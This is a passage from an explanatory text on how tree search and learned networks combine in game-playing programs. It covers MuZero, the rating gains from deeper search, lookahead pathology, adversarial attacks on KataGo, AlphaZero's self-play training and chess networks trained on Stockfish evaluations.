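All the programs described so far need the rules of the game to search. AlphaGo Zero used them to work out the position after each simulated move, list the legal replies and score finished games. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2020), by Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, introduced MuZero, a DeepMind program that learns a model to use in place of the rules.

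MuZero first converts the current position into a list of numbers called a hidden state. When the search tries a move, a network takes the hidden state and the move, and predicts the next hidden state and any points the move scores. Another network gives each hidden state a policy and a value. MuZero can then run MCTS much as AlphaGo Zero does, but it looks several moves ahead without constructing the boards in between.

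MuZero trains on stretches of recorded games. It starts from a real position and applies its model to the next five moves that were played. At each step, the training compares the model's predictions with the points scored, the search's choices and the eventual result, and adjusts the networks to reduce the errors. The hidden states only have to keep the information that helps with these predictions, so they do not have to resemble a board.

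MuZero still receives a list of legal moves for the current position. Deeper in the search tree it has no such list and may search illegal moves, though it learns to give them low probabilities. MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi, slightly surpassed it in Go, and learned to play 57 Atari games.

An inaccurate model can mislead the search, partly because each prediction starts from the previous one, so small errors accumulate. If a model had a 99% chance of predicting each step correctly from a correct position, only about 82% of its 20-step predictions would be right throughout.

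Search also tends to favour moves that the model overrates. If ten moves are all worth exactly zero and the model's estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 0.1, the best-looking move will appear to be worth about +0.15 on average. With 100 moves, the figure rises to about +0.25. Errors in a value function cause the same problem in any search. A learned model adds another source of error, because the attractive result may depend on an impossible event, such as an illegal capture.

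A third difficulty is that the model learns from games in which the program was already trying to play well. These games contain few examples of the moves that the program avoids, but a search needs accurate predictions about those moves to check whether the program is right to avoid them. In *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023), Jinke He and colleagues found that the model generalised poorly when evaluating policies unlike those it had learned from. This limits how far a search with the model can improve on the program's existing policy.

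How much this matters depends on the game. In Go, MuZero played as well with its own model as a version that searched with the real rules, even when Schrittwieser and colleagues gave it up to 10 seconds a move, about 100 times as long as in training. In the Atari games, longer searches helped only slightly, and the benefit levelled off at around 100 simulations. The team suggested that a less accurate model might be the reason.

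## How much strength lookahead adds, and why

The simplest way to measure what play-time search adds is to compare the same trained network's play with and without it. Silver and colleagues did this with AlphaGo Zero in their internal tournament of Go programs. It was rated 5,185 with search at five seconds a move, and 3,055 when the raw network always played its most probable move.

Taken literally, a gap of 2,130 points means that the raw network would score about one point in 200,000 games against the full program. Yet without examining any future positions, the raw network came within 90 points of AlphaGo Fan, the earlier version that beat the European champion Fan Hui in 2015. AlphaGo Fan rated 3,144 in the same tournament, and it searched using 176 graphics chips.

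The full program's strength depends on the quality of its network as well as on search. Silver and colleagues also trained four network designs on the same set of self-play games and compared them with the search fixed, again at five seconds a move. A newer type of layer added over 600 points, and merging the separate policy and value networks into one added about 600 more.

### The same comparison in chess and Atari games

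The best figures for chess come from *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024). The researchers built ChessBench, a large collection of positions scored by Stockfish, to train their own networks. They then ran a tournament between these networks and other programs, including AlphaZero and Leela. Each pair of programs played 400 games. The versions that used search had a limit of 400 simulations per move instead of a time limit.

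| Program | Policy only | Value network only | 400 simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1,777 | 1,992 | 2,470 |
| Leela | 2,292 | 2,418 | 2,858 |

These ratings are comparable only within the tournament. In total, search added 693 points to AlphaZero's policy and 566 to Leela's. In the middle column, the program tries every legal move and picks the one whose resulting position the value network rates worst for the opponent. This method looks one ply ahead and takes about 30 evaluations a move, though Ruoss and colleagues count it as playing without search. It accounts for 215 of the 693 points AlphaZero gained and 126 of Leela's 566.

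The Go and chess results aren't directly comparable, so they don't show that search matters three times as much in Go. AlphaGo Zero had five seconds a move on four of Google's specialised chips, which probably allowed many thousands of simulations rather than 400. The two tournaments also had different opponents, and frequent draws shrink rating differences in chess.

MuZero allows a better comparison between games because the same algorithm learned all of them. Schrittwieser and colleagues trained one network on Go with 800 simulations per move and another on the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man with 50. They then tested each with different amounts of search, including none. Both networks played better with search than without it throughout training, but longer searches helped much more in Go.

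The sizes of the two gains are hard to compare because Go strength is measured in Elo and Ms. Pac-Man performance in points, but their patterns differ. In Go, MuZero kept improving as its search time rose to 10 seconds a move, whereas its Atari scores soon levelled off. It already played the Atari games well when it followed its policy alone.

Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that the Atari policy had already learned most of what search could add. The time scale may also matter. Ten plies of Go can decide a fight, but ten Atari actions covered only two-thirds of a second of play, because MuZero chose an action every fourth frame at 60 frames a second.

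### What one more ply is worth

Researchers measured the value of search long before they could do so by turning it off in a program with a neural network. In the late 1970s Ken Thompson and Joe Condon of Bell Laboratories built Belle, a chess computer with custom circuits. According to the Computer History Museum's *Brute Force vs Knowledge*, it could examine 160,000 positions a second by 1980. Thompson had Belle play against copies of itself that searched one ply deeper.

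Heinz (2000), in *A New Self-Play Experiment in Computer Chess*, reviews experiments that measured how much playing strength each extra ply of search adds. In Thompson's first experiment, with depths from three to eight plies, each extra ply added an average of 246 rating points. In his second, run with Condon at depths of four to nine plies, each added an average of 217. Teams working with other chess programs later found gains of about 195 to 232 points per ply. These experiments showed little sign that the gains shrink as the search gets deeper, which most people had expected.

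Heinz argues that they could not have shown it, because the matches were too short. Thompson's had only 20 games each. If the deeper program scores 15 points out of 20, the standard error of its score is √(0.75 × 0.25 / 20), or about 10 percentage points. Its true expected score could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 94%, an advantage of 40 to 480 rating points. Heinz estimated that each match needed at least 1,000 games.

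He therefore ran a larger experiment with Fritz 6, a leading commercial program, at depths of up to 12 plies. Haworth (2002) gives the results for 3,000 games per match:

| Depths in plies | Deeper side won | Drawn | Deeper side lost | Rating gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 against 5 | 56.2% | 30.5% | 13.3% | 159 |
| 7 against 6 | 54.8% | 35.5% | 9.7% | 169 |
| 8 against 7 | 48.6% | 40.4% | 11.0% | 137 |
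| 9 against 8 | 47.8% | 41.2% | 11.1% | 134 |
| 10 against 9 | 41.7% | 48.4% | 9.9% | 115 |
| 11 against 10 | 37.5% | 50.8% | 11.7% | 92 |
| 12 against 11 | 35.3% | 53.1% | 11.6% | 84 |

The rating gain from an extra ply fell by about half. Much of that decline comes from draws, which rose from 31% to 53% of games. The deeper side lost about as often at 12 plies as at 8. Its wins per loss fell from 4.2 at the top of the table to 3.0 at the bottom, a much smaller decline than the one in rating gain.

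Each extra ply also takes more computation than the last. With 30 legal moves and perfect move ordering, alpha-beta needs about √30, or 5.5, times as much work to search one ply deeper. At that rate, 217 points per ply is about 88 points for each doubling of the work. Experiments that varied speed or time directly found similar or larger gains. The program Zugzwang gained 109 points per doubling of speed, over nine doublings, and TechMate gained 156 per doubling of time. A program must therefore multiply its computation to keep adding the same number of points.

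All of these figures come from programs playing copies of themselves. Heinz notes that researchers had not settled how well such rating gaps carry over to other opponents.

### Why looking further helps

Search adds strength partly because it checks the policy's suggested moves by examining what follows. Without search, the network has to rank the best move first, but with search it only has to give that move enough probability for the program to try it and check whether it works against the replies. In the opening trap described earlier, a policy may favor taking the queen, but a four-ply search finds the mate and rejects the capture.

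ChessBench's 10,000 puzzles show this effect. A program solves a puzzle only if it finds every move of the solution. AlphaZero's policy failed on 44% of the puzzles, and searching with 400 simulations cut that to 4%. Leela's failures fell from 11% to 0.4%. Puzzles favour calculation more than ordinary positions do, since each has a concrete solution to find.

Positions also tend to be easier to judge later in a line. In a Go ladder, for example, one player chases a few stones diagonally across the board, and nearly every move is forced. The chase succeeds unless a stone on the far side of the board blocks its path, so a network evaluating the first position has to connect two distant parts of the board. Once a search has played out the moves, the stones have either escaped or been captured. Human beginners learn about ladders early, but Silver and colleagues were surprised to find that AlphaGo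 Zero learned to handle them only late in training. At the end of a game, the rules determine the result, so the program doesn't need to judge the position.

A search can also run longer on positions where more search helps, while a typical network does the same amount of calculation on every position. In an experiment that Heinz describes, Robert Hyatt and Monty Newborn ran the chess program Crafty on 347 positions, to a depth of 14 plies. Between 9 and 14 plies, each extra ply changed the program's preferred move in only about 15–17% of positions. A program that could recognise those positions would do well to search them more deeply than the rest.

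Stockfish played better when it could divide its thinking time unevenly among the moves in a position. Ruoss and colleagues entered two versions of it in their tournament, each with about 1.5 seconds per position. One had to spend 50 milliseconds on each legal move and rated 2,711. The other could divide the time freely and rated 2,935. Some of the difference probably comes from pruning, because a program that searches each move separately cannot use one move's score to reject another.

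Finally, a search works on the position on the board, while a network has to generalise from its training examples. ChessBench's largest training set covers 10 million games, but only 14.7% of the positions in its test games also occur there, mostly from the openings. The rules apply to every position, so if an imitator's mistake leads to a strange one, a search can still calculate what follows. But it has to evaluate the positions where it stops, and a learned value function may be unreliable there.

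### A limit on the cost of bad evaluations

A standard mathematical result limits how much a program can lose through errors in its value function. It applies to problems that discount the future, so that a point earned n steps from now counts as only γ^n points today, where the discount factor γ is a little below 1. Suppose a program knows the rules, examines every sequence of h moves, and scores the final positions with a value function that is never wrong by more than e. If it searches again before every move, its total loss compared with perfect play is at most

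2γ^h e / (1 − γ)

The proof takes three steps:

1. The estimates at the end of the search lie h steps in the future, so discounting shrinks their errors to at most γ^h e.
2. The program may overrate the move it chooses by that much and underrate the best move by as much again. A single decision can therefore cost at most 2γ^h e.
3. The program faces the same risk at every later step, but later losses count for less. Adding them up gives 2γ^h e × (1 + γ + γ² + …), and the sum in brackets equals 1 / (1 − γ).

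For example, if the value function is wrong by up to one point and γ is 0.9, the limit is 18 points for a one-step search, 7 for ten steps and 2.4 for twenty. Schrittwieser and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.997 for Atari games, which, with the same error, gives a limit of 665 points for one step and still 574 for fifty. Searching deeper reduces the limit quickly only if future rewards are heavily discounted.

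In chess and Go, a win counts the same after 20 moves as after 200, so MuZero uses a discount factor of 1 in board games, and the formula then divides by zero. If the program makes at most T moves, there is still a finite limit on how much it can lose, 2eT, but this limit does not depend on h. For a value function with errors of up to 0.05, the limit over a 40-move game is 4. That rules nothing out, because the program can never lose more than 2 when a win is worth +1 and a loss −1.

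The result is uninformative here because it assumes that evaluations may be just as wrong at the end of a long line as at the start. It leaves out cases like ladders, where looking further makes the position easier to judge, and cases where the search reaches the end of the game.

### Games in which deeper search chooses worse

Without that advantage, a deeper search can make a program play worse. Researchers call this game-tree pathology, and Don Beal, Dana Nau and Judea Pearl studied it in artificial games in the early 1980s.

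A simplified example shows how it happens. Every position has two legal moves. Chance decides the results at the ends of the tree independently, with the odds set so that the player to move is winning in 62% of positions at every level. The program's evaluation classifies each position as won or lost and is wrong 10% of the time, regardless of depth.

Now let the program search one ply. In a lost position, both moves lose, and the program sees this only if it judges both resulting positions correctly. The chance of an error is therefore 1 − 0.9², or 19%. In a position with one winning move, the error rate is 9%, because the program must misjudge the winning move and judge the losing one correctly. With two winning moves it is 1%. Averaged over all positions, the error rate comes to 11.7%, higher than with no search at all. Repeating the calculation gives these results:

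| Plies searched | Positions misjudged |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0% |
| 1 | 11.7% |
| 2 | 14.1% |
| 3 | 16.0% |
| 4 | 19.3% |

Minimax selects the highest and lowest scores, so it also selects scores that are wrong because they are too high or too low, and each extra ply adds more of these errors to select from.

Chess programs play better when they search deeper, so real games must differ from this one in some way. Abramson (2013), in *A Cure for Pathological Behavior in Games that Use Minimax*, first presented in 1985, tested one possible difference by running a program with two evaluation functions. Deeper search led to worse decisions when the function detected wins only at the bottom of the tree, but not when it detected them at various levels. Chess resembles the second case, since checkmate can occur at almost any depth.

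Another difference is that neighbouring positions in real games tend to have similar values. A player who is a rook ahead is usually still ahead after any sensible move. *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2022) summarises a 2010 analysis by Nau and colleagues, who found that pathology was worst in games with many legal moves, little similarity between nearby positions and an evaluation with only a few possible values. My example had the last two properties. The problem was rare in real games, but Nau and colleagues found it in certain chess sub-games and variants of Kalah, a game of moving stones between pits.

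### Beating superhuman Go programs

A search can also fail because its network makes the same mistake throughout the tree. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, looked for such mistakes in KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo learns from self-play and uses MCTS, much like AlphaZero.

The researchers trained an adversary purely to beat KataGo. It played many games against a fixed copy of the program and learned only from its own moves. When it searched, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. Their first adversary beat the raw network in 99.9% of games by tricking it into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead. A simple rule against passing too early stopped this, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games against the corrected program.

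Wang and colleagues then trained a second adversary against the corrected version. This one gets KataGo to form a large ring of connected stones, surrounds the ring and captures it. It also worked against the original program, and a great deal of search did not stop it. KataGo measures search in visits, which are roughly equivalent to simulations:

| KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's wins | Games |
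|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

Wang and colleagues estimate that at 4,096 visits, KataGo is already much stronger than the best humans. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. Search clearly helps, since the adversary's win rate falls from 100% to 72%. The last two rows cover only 50 games each, so the difference between them could be chance.

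The adversary loses to amateurs, and giving it more than 600 visits a move does not improve its results. One member of the team, a Go expert, learned its strategy by studying its games and won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. He also won after giving the program nine extra stones at the start, an enormous advantage.

KataGo usually puts its chance of winning above 99% for most of these games, and often detects the danger only one move before it loses the ring. This suggests why search helps so little. The program can detect the problem only by following a line all the way to the capture. If it stops earlier, it relies on the same network's evaluation, which rates the ring as safe with high confidence. Exploring more lines repeats the same error, so averaging the evaluations does not help.

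KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions in which the attack was under way. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of its 50 games against a new KataGo network that used only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the improved networks, and it won 47% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits and 17.5% when it used 100,000.

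Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences more thoroughly. They examined later KataGo networks with more of this special training. They also trained a network through nine rounds in which an adversary and a defender took turns to improve. Finally, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. They trained new adversaries against each defence, and all the attacks in this table involve a ring:

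| Defended program | Visits per move | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Network after nine rounds of training | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The 27% figure comes from *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the work by the research institute FAR.AI. The defences can't be ranked from these rows, because each adversary had a different amount of training. Training the final adversary against the nine-round network took only 26% of the computation used for the defence.

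The defences did make some attacks harder to carry out against a program that searched. Tseng and colleagues trained a separate adversary against the nine-round network, using less than 5% of the defender's computation. The adversary won 81% of games when the network had 512 visits a move, but only 4% when it had 4,096. A different kind of attack, which gets KataGo to give away two stones needlessly, beat the December 2023 network in 91% of games at 512 visits and also became less effective with more search.

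The vision transformer's failure makes it unlikely that convolutional networks are the cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play instead. A program that trains only against itself faces an opponent with the same blind spots, so that opponent may rarely exploit the mistake.

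## Search as a teacher

The version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui used search only to choose moves during games. AlphaGo Zero also used search to train its network, which learned to copy the search's choices. Each improvement in the network made the next searches stronger.

### The training loop

Two groups developed this method independently in 2017. Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, called it expert iteration and tested it on Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a grid of hexagons. The "expert" is a tree search and the "apprentice" is a neural network. Each round has three steps:

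1. The apprentice plays games against itself, and the expert searches positions from those games.
2. The apprentice trains to predict the expert's choices.
3. The expert uses the new apprentice to guide its search, which makes the expert stronger.

Step 2 is imitation learning, as in Maia, but the network copies the program's own choices after a search has improved them. Unlike a fixed set of human game records, the expert's choices get better every round. The expert can also evaluate any position that the apprentice reaches, as the DAgger method described earlier requires. Anthony and colleagues point out that one version of their method is DAgger with step 3 added.

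In their experiments, the first expert was a plain MCTS that ran 10,000 simulations a move with random rollouts and no network. They trained a network on about 400,000 of its decisions. Playing without search, the network won 87 of 162 games against the search it had copied. When the network guided the search, the combination won 97% of games against the plain search. Doubling the plain search's simulations gave a win rate of only 56%. After many more rounds, the networks alone were comfortably stronger than the searches from early in training.

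The team also compared two kinds of training target. One network learned only which move the search chose, while the other learned the share of simulations the search spent on each move. The two networks predicted the search's chosen move about equally well (53.0% and 52.3% of the time), but the second was about 50 Elo points stronger. When two moves are nearly equal, the search divides its simulations between them, so the second network is penalized little in training for preferring the wrong one, and positions where the choice matters get more weight.

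### AlphaGo Zero's loss

AlphaGo Zero also learns from the shares of simulations. Its search chooses every move in the training games, and for each position the program stores the search's visit counts and the eventual winner. One network supplies both the policy, p, and the value, v. Silver and colleagues train it to reduce

loss = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + c‖θ‖²

where the sum covers all the moves a.

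The first term trains the value function. The result, z, is +1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 if that player lost. If the network gave the position a value of +0.5, the term is 0.25 after a win and 2.25 after a loss. A single result is a noisy measure of a position's value, since a player can lose from a good position, but these errors tend to average out over many games.

The second term trains the policy to match π(a), the share of visits that the search gave each move. The six-simulation search described earlier makes a convenient example:

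| Move | Network's policy, p | Visits | Target, π |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 2 | 0.33 |
| B | 0.30 | 4 | 0.67 |
| C | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |

The term is −(0.33 × log 0.60 + 0.67 × log 0.30), or about 0.97. Training lowers it by raising the probability of B and reducing the others. It would reach its minimum, 0.64, if the policy matched the target exactly. The next time the program searches this position, it starts with a higher probability for B and can use its simulations to look further ahead along the lines that follow B.

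In the third term, θ stands for all the network's weights, ‖θ‖² is the sum of their squares, and c is 0.0001. This small penalty on large weights makes the network less likely to fit the quirks of particular games.

The network starts with random weights, so its first policies and values are worthless. The first useful information comes from finished games, because the rules determine who won. The program also needs varied games, or it might never test a move that it wrongly rates as bad. For the first 30 moves of each training game, AlphaGo Zero picks moves at random in proportion to their visit counts. It also adds random noise to the policy at the start of every search.

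### Self-taught against human-trained

In its first full training run, which lasted about three days, AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself, with 1,600 simulations for each move. After 36 hours it was stronger than AlphaGo Lee, the version that had beaten Lee Sedol. After 72 hours, Silver and colleagues had the two programs play each other under the same time limits as the human match. AlphaGo Zero won 100–0, using 4 of Google's specialised chips against AlphaGo Lee's 48.

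The team also ran a controlled comparison. They trained a second network of the same design on human games from the KGS server, again for three days, and gave both networks the same kind of search. They then tested the networks' predictions on professional games:

| | Human-trained | Self-taught |
|---|---|---|
| Professional moves matched | 54.3% | 49.0% |
| Error in predicting the winner | 0.207 | 0.177 |

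The human-trained network predicted expert moves better, but the self-taught player beat it within the first 24 hours of training. The self-taught network also predicted winners better, with a lower mean squared error (second row, on a scale from 0 to 1). The paper's main text gives the opposite result for winners, but its table of errors favours the self-taught network.

The comparison shows that a network can become a much stronger player while matching fewer expert moves. It is unclear how much of the difference came from the search's better moves, because the self-taught network was also trained on far more data. The KGS collection used for the original AlphaGo held about 30 million positions, equivalent to about 150,000 games of 200 moves each. AlphaGo Zero played more than 30 times as many games.

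Human games could still be useful as a starting point. AlphaGo Master, which beat top professionals 60–0 online in January 2017, first learned from human moves and then trained with the same loop. A larger AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days on 29 million of its own games, beat Master 89–11. Master also used hand-designed inputs and rollouts, so the match does not isolate the effect of the human games, but it shows that AlphaGo Zero could reach this level without them.

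### The cost of training

AlphaZero applied the same loop and almost the same loss to chess, shogi and Go, with z set to 0 for a draw. It also simplified the procedure by always generating training games with its latest network, whereas AlphaGo Zero used a new network only after it had won more than 55% of 400 games against the current best one.

Silver and colleagues report that AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after 4 hours of training, the champion shogi program Elmo after less than 2 hours, and AlphaGo Lee after 8 hours. Training was this fast because 5,000 of Google's chips generated games at once, doing in 4 hours what would take one chip more than two years.

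The loop now takes much less computing power. In *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (Braun, 2026), a single computer with eight graphics chips trained a chess network from scratch in two and a half days, using 3.25 million games. With 100,000 simulations a move, the program reached a rating of 3,251 in matches against Stockfish 13 at fixed search limits.

Most of the computation goes into the searches, so designers must choose how many simulations to run for each training move. A short search may mostly favor the moves the network already prefers, which teaches it little. A long search gives better targets, but the program completes fewer games.

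A short search can even make the policy worse. In the example above, the target for move C is zero although the search never tried C, so training would reduce C's probability without any evidence against it. *Policy Improvement by Planning with Gumbel* (Danihelka, Guez and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which leaving a move untried lowers the average score. Three moves are worth 0, 0 and 1, and the policy gives them probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. A player who follows the policy scores 0.2 on average. A program with two simulations that tries only the two most probable moves never finds the good one, and scores 0.

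Suppose the program instead draws two different moves at random according to the policy and plays the better one. The first draw alone would score 0.2 on average, and adding the second cannot lower that average. In this example, the program finds the good move about 49% of the time. Gumbel AlphaZero, named after the probability distribution it uses for the draws, also takes the policy's preferences into account when it compares the moves. Danihelka and colleagues proved that its choice is still at least as good as the policy's on average, if the search evaluates the moves correctly.

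They also changed the training target. Gumbel AlphaZero gives untried moves the position's estimated average value, which is 0.2 in the example. The two moves it tried were worth 0, so training raises the probability of the untried move. The team trained programs on 9×9 Go with as few as two simulations a move. The original AlphaZero method works well with many simulations, but the changes greatly improved play when there were few.

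### Which use of search matters most

In a program like MuZero, search supplies the policy targets, chooses the moves in training games and chooses the moves in real play. Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), in *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, turned these uses off separately. They tested MuZero in eight environments:

- the Atari games Ms. Pac-Man and Hero
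- Minipacman, a simplified Pac-Man with changing mazes
- Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets
- 9×9 Go
- three simulated bodies to control: Acrobot (a double pendulum), Cheetah and Humanoid

They scored each version on a scale where 0 is an untrained network and 100 is the full program:

| Where MuZero used its full search | Median score |
|---|---|
| Nowhere | 46.7 |
| Policy targets only | 68.5 |
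| Training moves only | 66.7 |
| Policy targets and training moves | 90.3 |
| Training and play | 100 |

The version in the first row still looked one step ahead to compute its targets, so it used some search. Adding the full search to training brought the score to 90.3, and searching during play added less than 10 points.

The median hides large differences between environments. These are the scores of networks that trained with search and then played without it:

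| Environment | Score without play-time search |
|---|---|
| Hero | 100.3 |
| Minipacman | 96.8 |
| Cheetah | 94.8 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 92.5 |
| Sokoban | 88.1 |
| Humanoid | 87.7 |
| 9×9 Go | 55.5 |
| Acrobot | 32.6 |

In Go, the full program won 72% of its games against Pachi and the network alone won 40%, a difference of about 235 points under the Elo formula. AlphaGo Zero gained far more from search during play, but it played on the full board and could run many more simulations than the 150 per move used here. The result that training matters most therefore holds for most of these environments, but not for Go at full scale.

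Training with searches that looked only two steps ahead produced reasonably strong networks, even in Sokoban and Go, although deeper searches did better in those two games. In many environments, too many simulations during training made the final network worse.

The quality of the search matters too. *Policy Gradient Search* (Anthony, Nishihara and colleagues, 2019) compared three search methods for expert iteration in Hex. MCTS was the strongest, and the weakest was a simpler search that does not adjust its later moves as results come in. With the same network, MCTS was nearly 90 Elo points stronger on average than the simpler search. The network trained with MCTS also played better without any search, and its lead grew during training as each round built on the last.

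### Training without search

These experiments show that search can improve training, but they don't show that strong play requires search. Anthony and colleagues compared expert iteration with REINFORCE, an older method that makes every move from a won game more likely and every move from a lost game less likely. Expert iteration learned faster and produced stronger Hex networks from the same starting point. REINFORCE uses only one result per game, which doesn't identify the moves that caused it, whereas a search compares the moves in each position.

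Newer methods without deep search do much better. *Muesli* (Hessel, Danihelka and colleagues, 2021) matched MuZero's performance on Atari games while acting directly from its policy. But MuZero gained little from longer searches in those games, so board games are a harder test of these methods.

Ota, Osa and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Regularized Policy Optimization for Stable and Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, tried this with a program called KLENT. Its network predicts a policy, p(a), and a separate value, Q(a), for every legal move. The program then calculates its training target directly from these predictions:

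new probability of a ∝ exp[(Q(a) + β log p(a)) / (α + β)]

Moves with higher predicted values become more likely. A larger β keeps the new policy closer to the old one, which prevents sudden changes while the program plays against itself and its opponent is also changing. A larger α keeps the policy more random, so the program continues to explore. Ota and colleagues set α to 0.03 and β to 0.1. If the old policy gives three moves probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, and their predicted values are −0.1, +0.1 and 0, the new probabilities are 0.23, 0.64 and 0.13. A search might make much the same correction, but here the program has not examined any future positions.

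The team tested KLENT on 9×9 Go, Hex, Othello and small versions of chess and shogi. They measured the computation used in training by counting how often each program used the rules to work out a new position. KLENT does this once for each training move, while a program that searches does it many times. KLENT needed 75 million such calculations to reach an average win rate of 50% against a fixed set of opponents, while Gumbel AlphaZero needed 300 million. All the programs played without search in this test.

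Ota and colleagues then trained each program with 800 million evaluations and let it search during play, with 800 simulations a move for both sides:

| Game | AlphaZero | Gumbel AlphaZero | KLENT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small shogi | 31% | 67% | 63% |
| Small chess | 64% | 70% | 81% |
| 9×9 Go | 7% | 37% | 89% |
| Hex | 8% | 47% | 98% |
| Othello | 51% | 47% | 55% |
| Average | 32.2% | 53.6% | 77.2% |

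KLENT's advantage was largest in Go and Hex, which have many more legal moves than the other three games, so searching them takes more computation. The results also show that a network can work well inside a search even if it was trained without one.

This is good evidence that training with search is not the most efficient method when computing power is limited, but it is weaker evidence about the highest level a program can reach. KLENT learned about as efficiently as AlphaZero on the full 19×19 Go board, but Ota and colleagues trained both programs on a much smaller scale than DeepMind's. They acknowledge that training with search may still produce stronger players when thousands of graphics chips are available.

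### Weak policies behind strong searches

AlphaZero's training aims to make the whole program strong, and the network can remain weak in places where the search corrects it. Braun measured the same chess network with different amounts of search:

| Simulations per move | Rating |
|---|---|
| None | 1,658 |
| 100 | 2,456 |
| 1,000 | 2,925 |
| 10,000 | 3,114 |
| 100,000 | 3,251 |

The network trained on searches of 300 to 800 simulations, but without search it was about 800 rating points weaker than a search of only 100 simulations. Each rating comes from 100 games against one opponent. Ratings against a second opponent differed by up to 128 points, far less than the 800-point gap. The network has only 6.3 million parameters, and a larger one might copy the searches better.

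Grupen (2023), in *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior*, identified failures in AlphaZero's policy and value networks that search had hidden. For example, the two can disagree, so that the policy gives almost no probability to a move even though the value function rates the resulting position as winning. The loss compares the policy with the search and the value with the game's result, but does not compare the policy and value with each other. Grupen made the program more robust by changing its exploration and value estimates so that the policy and value function agreed more closely.

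The value function can also be unreliable for some moves. Hamrick and colleagues replaced MuZero's usual search during play with one that tried every move equally and used the real environment instead of the learned model. Performance fell sharply, to below that of the policy alone. They concluded that the value function was probably unreliable for moves that the policy rarely chose. MCTS normally avoids this problem because the policy steers it away from those moves.

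Raw networks may be weak simply because a network with a fixed amount of computation per position cannot reproduce everything that a search finds by calculation. The choice of training positions might also explain the weakness, since AlphaZero's search chooses the moves in its training games and the network may see few of the positions it would reach through its own mistakes. But Hamrick and colleagues' results count against this second explanation. In all eight environments, networks that learned from search targets played better on their own when the search had also chosen the training moves.

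## Compressing search into a network

Ruoss and colleagues trained chess networks to replace search, whereas AlphaZero trains a network to guide it. They call their approach amortized planning because Stockfish searches once, before training, and the network reuses the results in every later game.

### Fifteen billion move values

ChessBench's largest training set starts from 10 million human games on Lichess, which contain about 530 million different positions. Stockfish 16 scored every legal move in each position, spending 50 milliseconds on each move, for a total of 15.3 billion moves. The training set uses the human games only as a source of realistic positions and leaves out which moves the humans played.

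Stockfish gives a score, c, in hundredths of a pawn, which the researchers convert to an estimated chance of winning:

win percentage = 100 / (1 + e^(−0.00368c))

A lead of one pawn converts to 59%, and a lead of nine pawns to 96%.

The network takes a position and one legal move and predicts the move's win percentage. It divides the range from 0 to 100% into 128 equal bins and gives each bin a probability. The program averages the bins' values, weighted by these probabilities, so a move with a 75% chance of a value near 60% and a 25% chance of one near 40% is worth about 55%. It repeats this for every legal move and plays the one with the highest average.

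The largest network, with 270 million parameters, reached a Lichess blitz rating of 2,895 in 174 games against humans, but only 2,299 in 228 games played mostly against bots. Ruoss and colleagues suggest three possible reasons for the difference. Humans often resign lost positions, so the network doesn't have to finish the game. The human and bot populations rarely play each other, so their ratings may not be comparable. Bots may also exploit tactical mistakes more reliably. Chess masters who studied the games found that most of the losses to bots resulted from a single tactical blunder.

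The network was weaker than Stockfish, the engine that labeled its training data. In the researchers' own tournament, Stockfish rated 2,711 with the settings used for labeling, 412 points above the network. By the Elo formula, the network would be expected to score about 9 points in 100 games against it. The network also failed 4.6% of the puzzles, compared with 0.2% for Stockfish. Increasing the network from 9 million to 136 million parameters had added 234 rating points, but doubling it from there added only 40, and the researchers could not tell whether still larger networks would close the gap.

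### Values or best moves

A cheaper form of imitation would record only Stockfish's best move in each position. Ruoss and colleagues compared this with two kinds of value training, using networks of 9 million parameters. Each column below is a separate tournament, with the network trained on best moves set to zero:

| What the network learned to predict | Same number of games | Same number of examples |
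|---|---|---|
| Value of each move | +492 | +252 |
| Value of each position | +257 | +264 |
| Best move only | 0 | 0 |

A million games supply about 1.6 billion move values but only 55 million positions. This difference in data explains the gap between the first two rows, which disappears when every network is trained on 40 million examples. Both value networks still score about 250 points higher than the third network.

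The likely reason is that a best-move label leaves out how much the choice matters. A position with two equally good moves gets the same kind of label as one where every move but the best loses. The network trained on best moves matched Stockfish's choice almost as often as the network trained on position values (56.7% against 58.5%), but it solved far fewer puzzles (65.7% against 77.5%). Ruoss and colleagues suspect that training on a full distribution over moves would close most of the gap. The Hex experiments described earlier also support this.

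However, the value networks also use more computation during play, because they run once for every legal move while the best-move network runs once per position. The experiment does not separate the effect of this extra computation from the effect of the richer labels.

Better labels alone did not improve the small network's puzzle accuracy, which was 84.0% when Stockfish spent 50 milliseconds per move on the labels and 83.3% when it spent half a second. The bottleneck at this size seems to have been the network rather than the labels.

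### How much search "without search" involves

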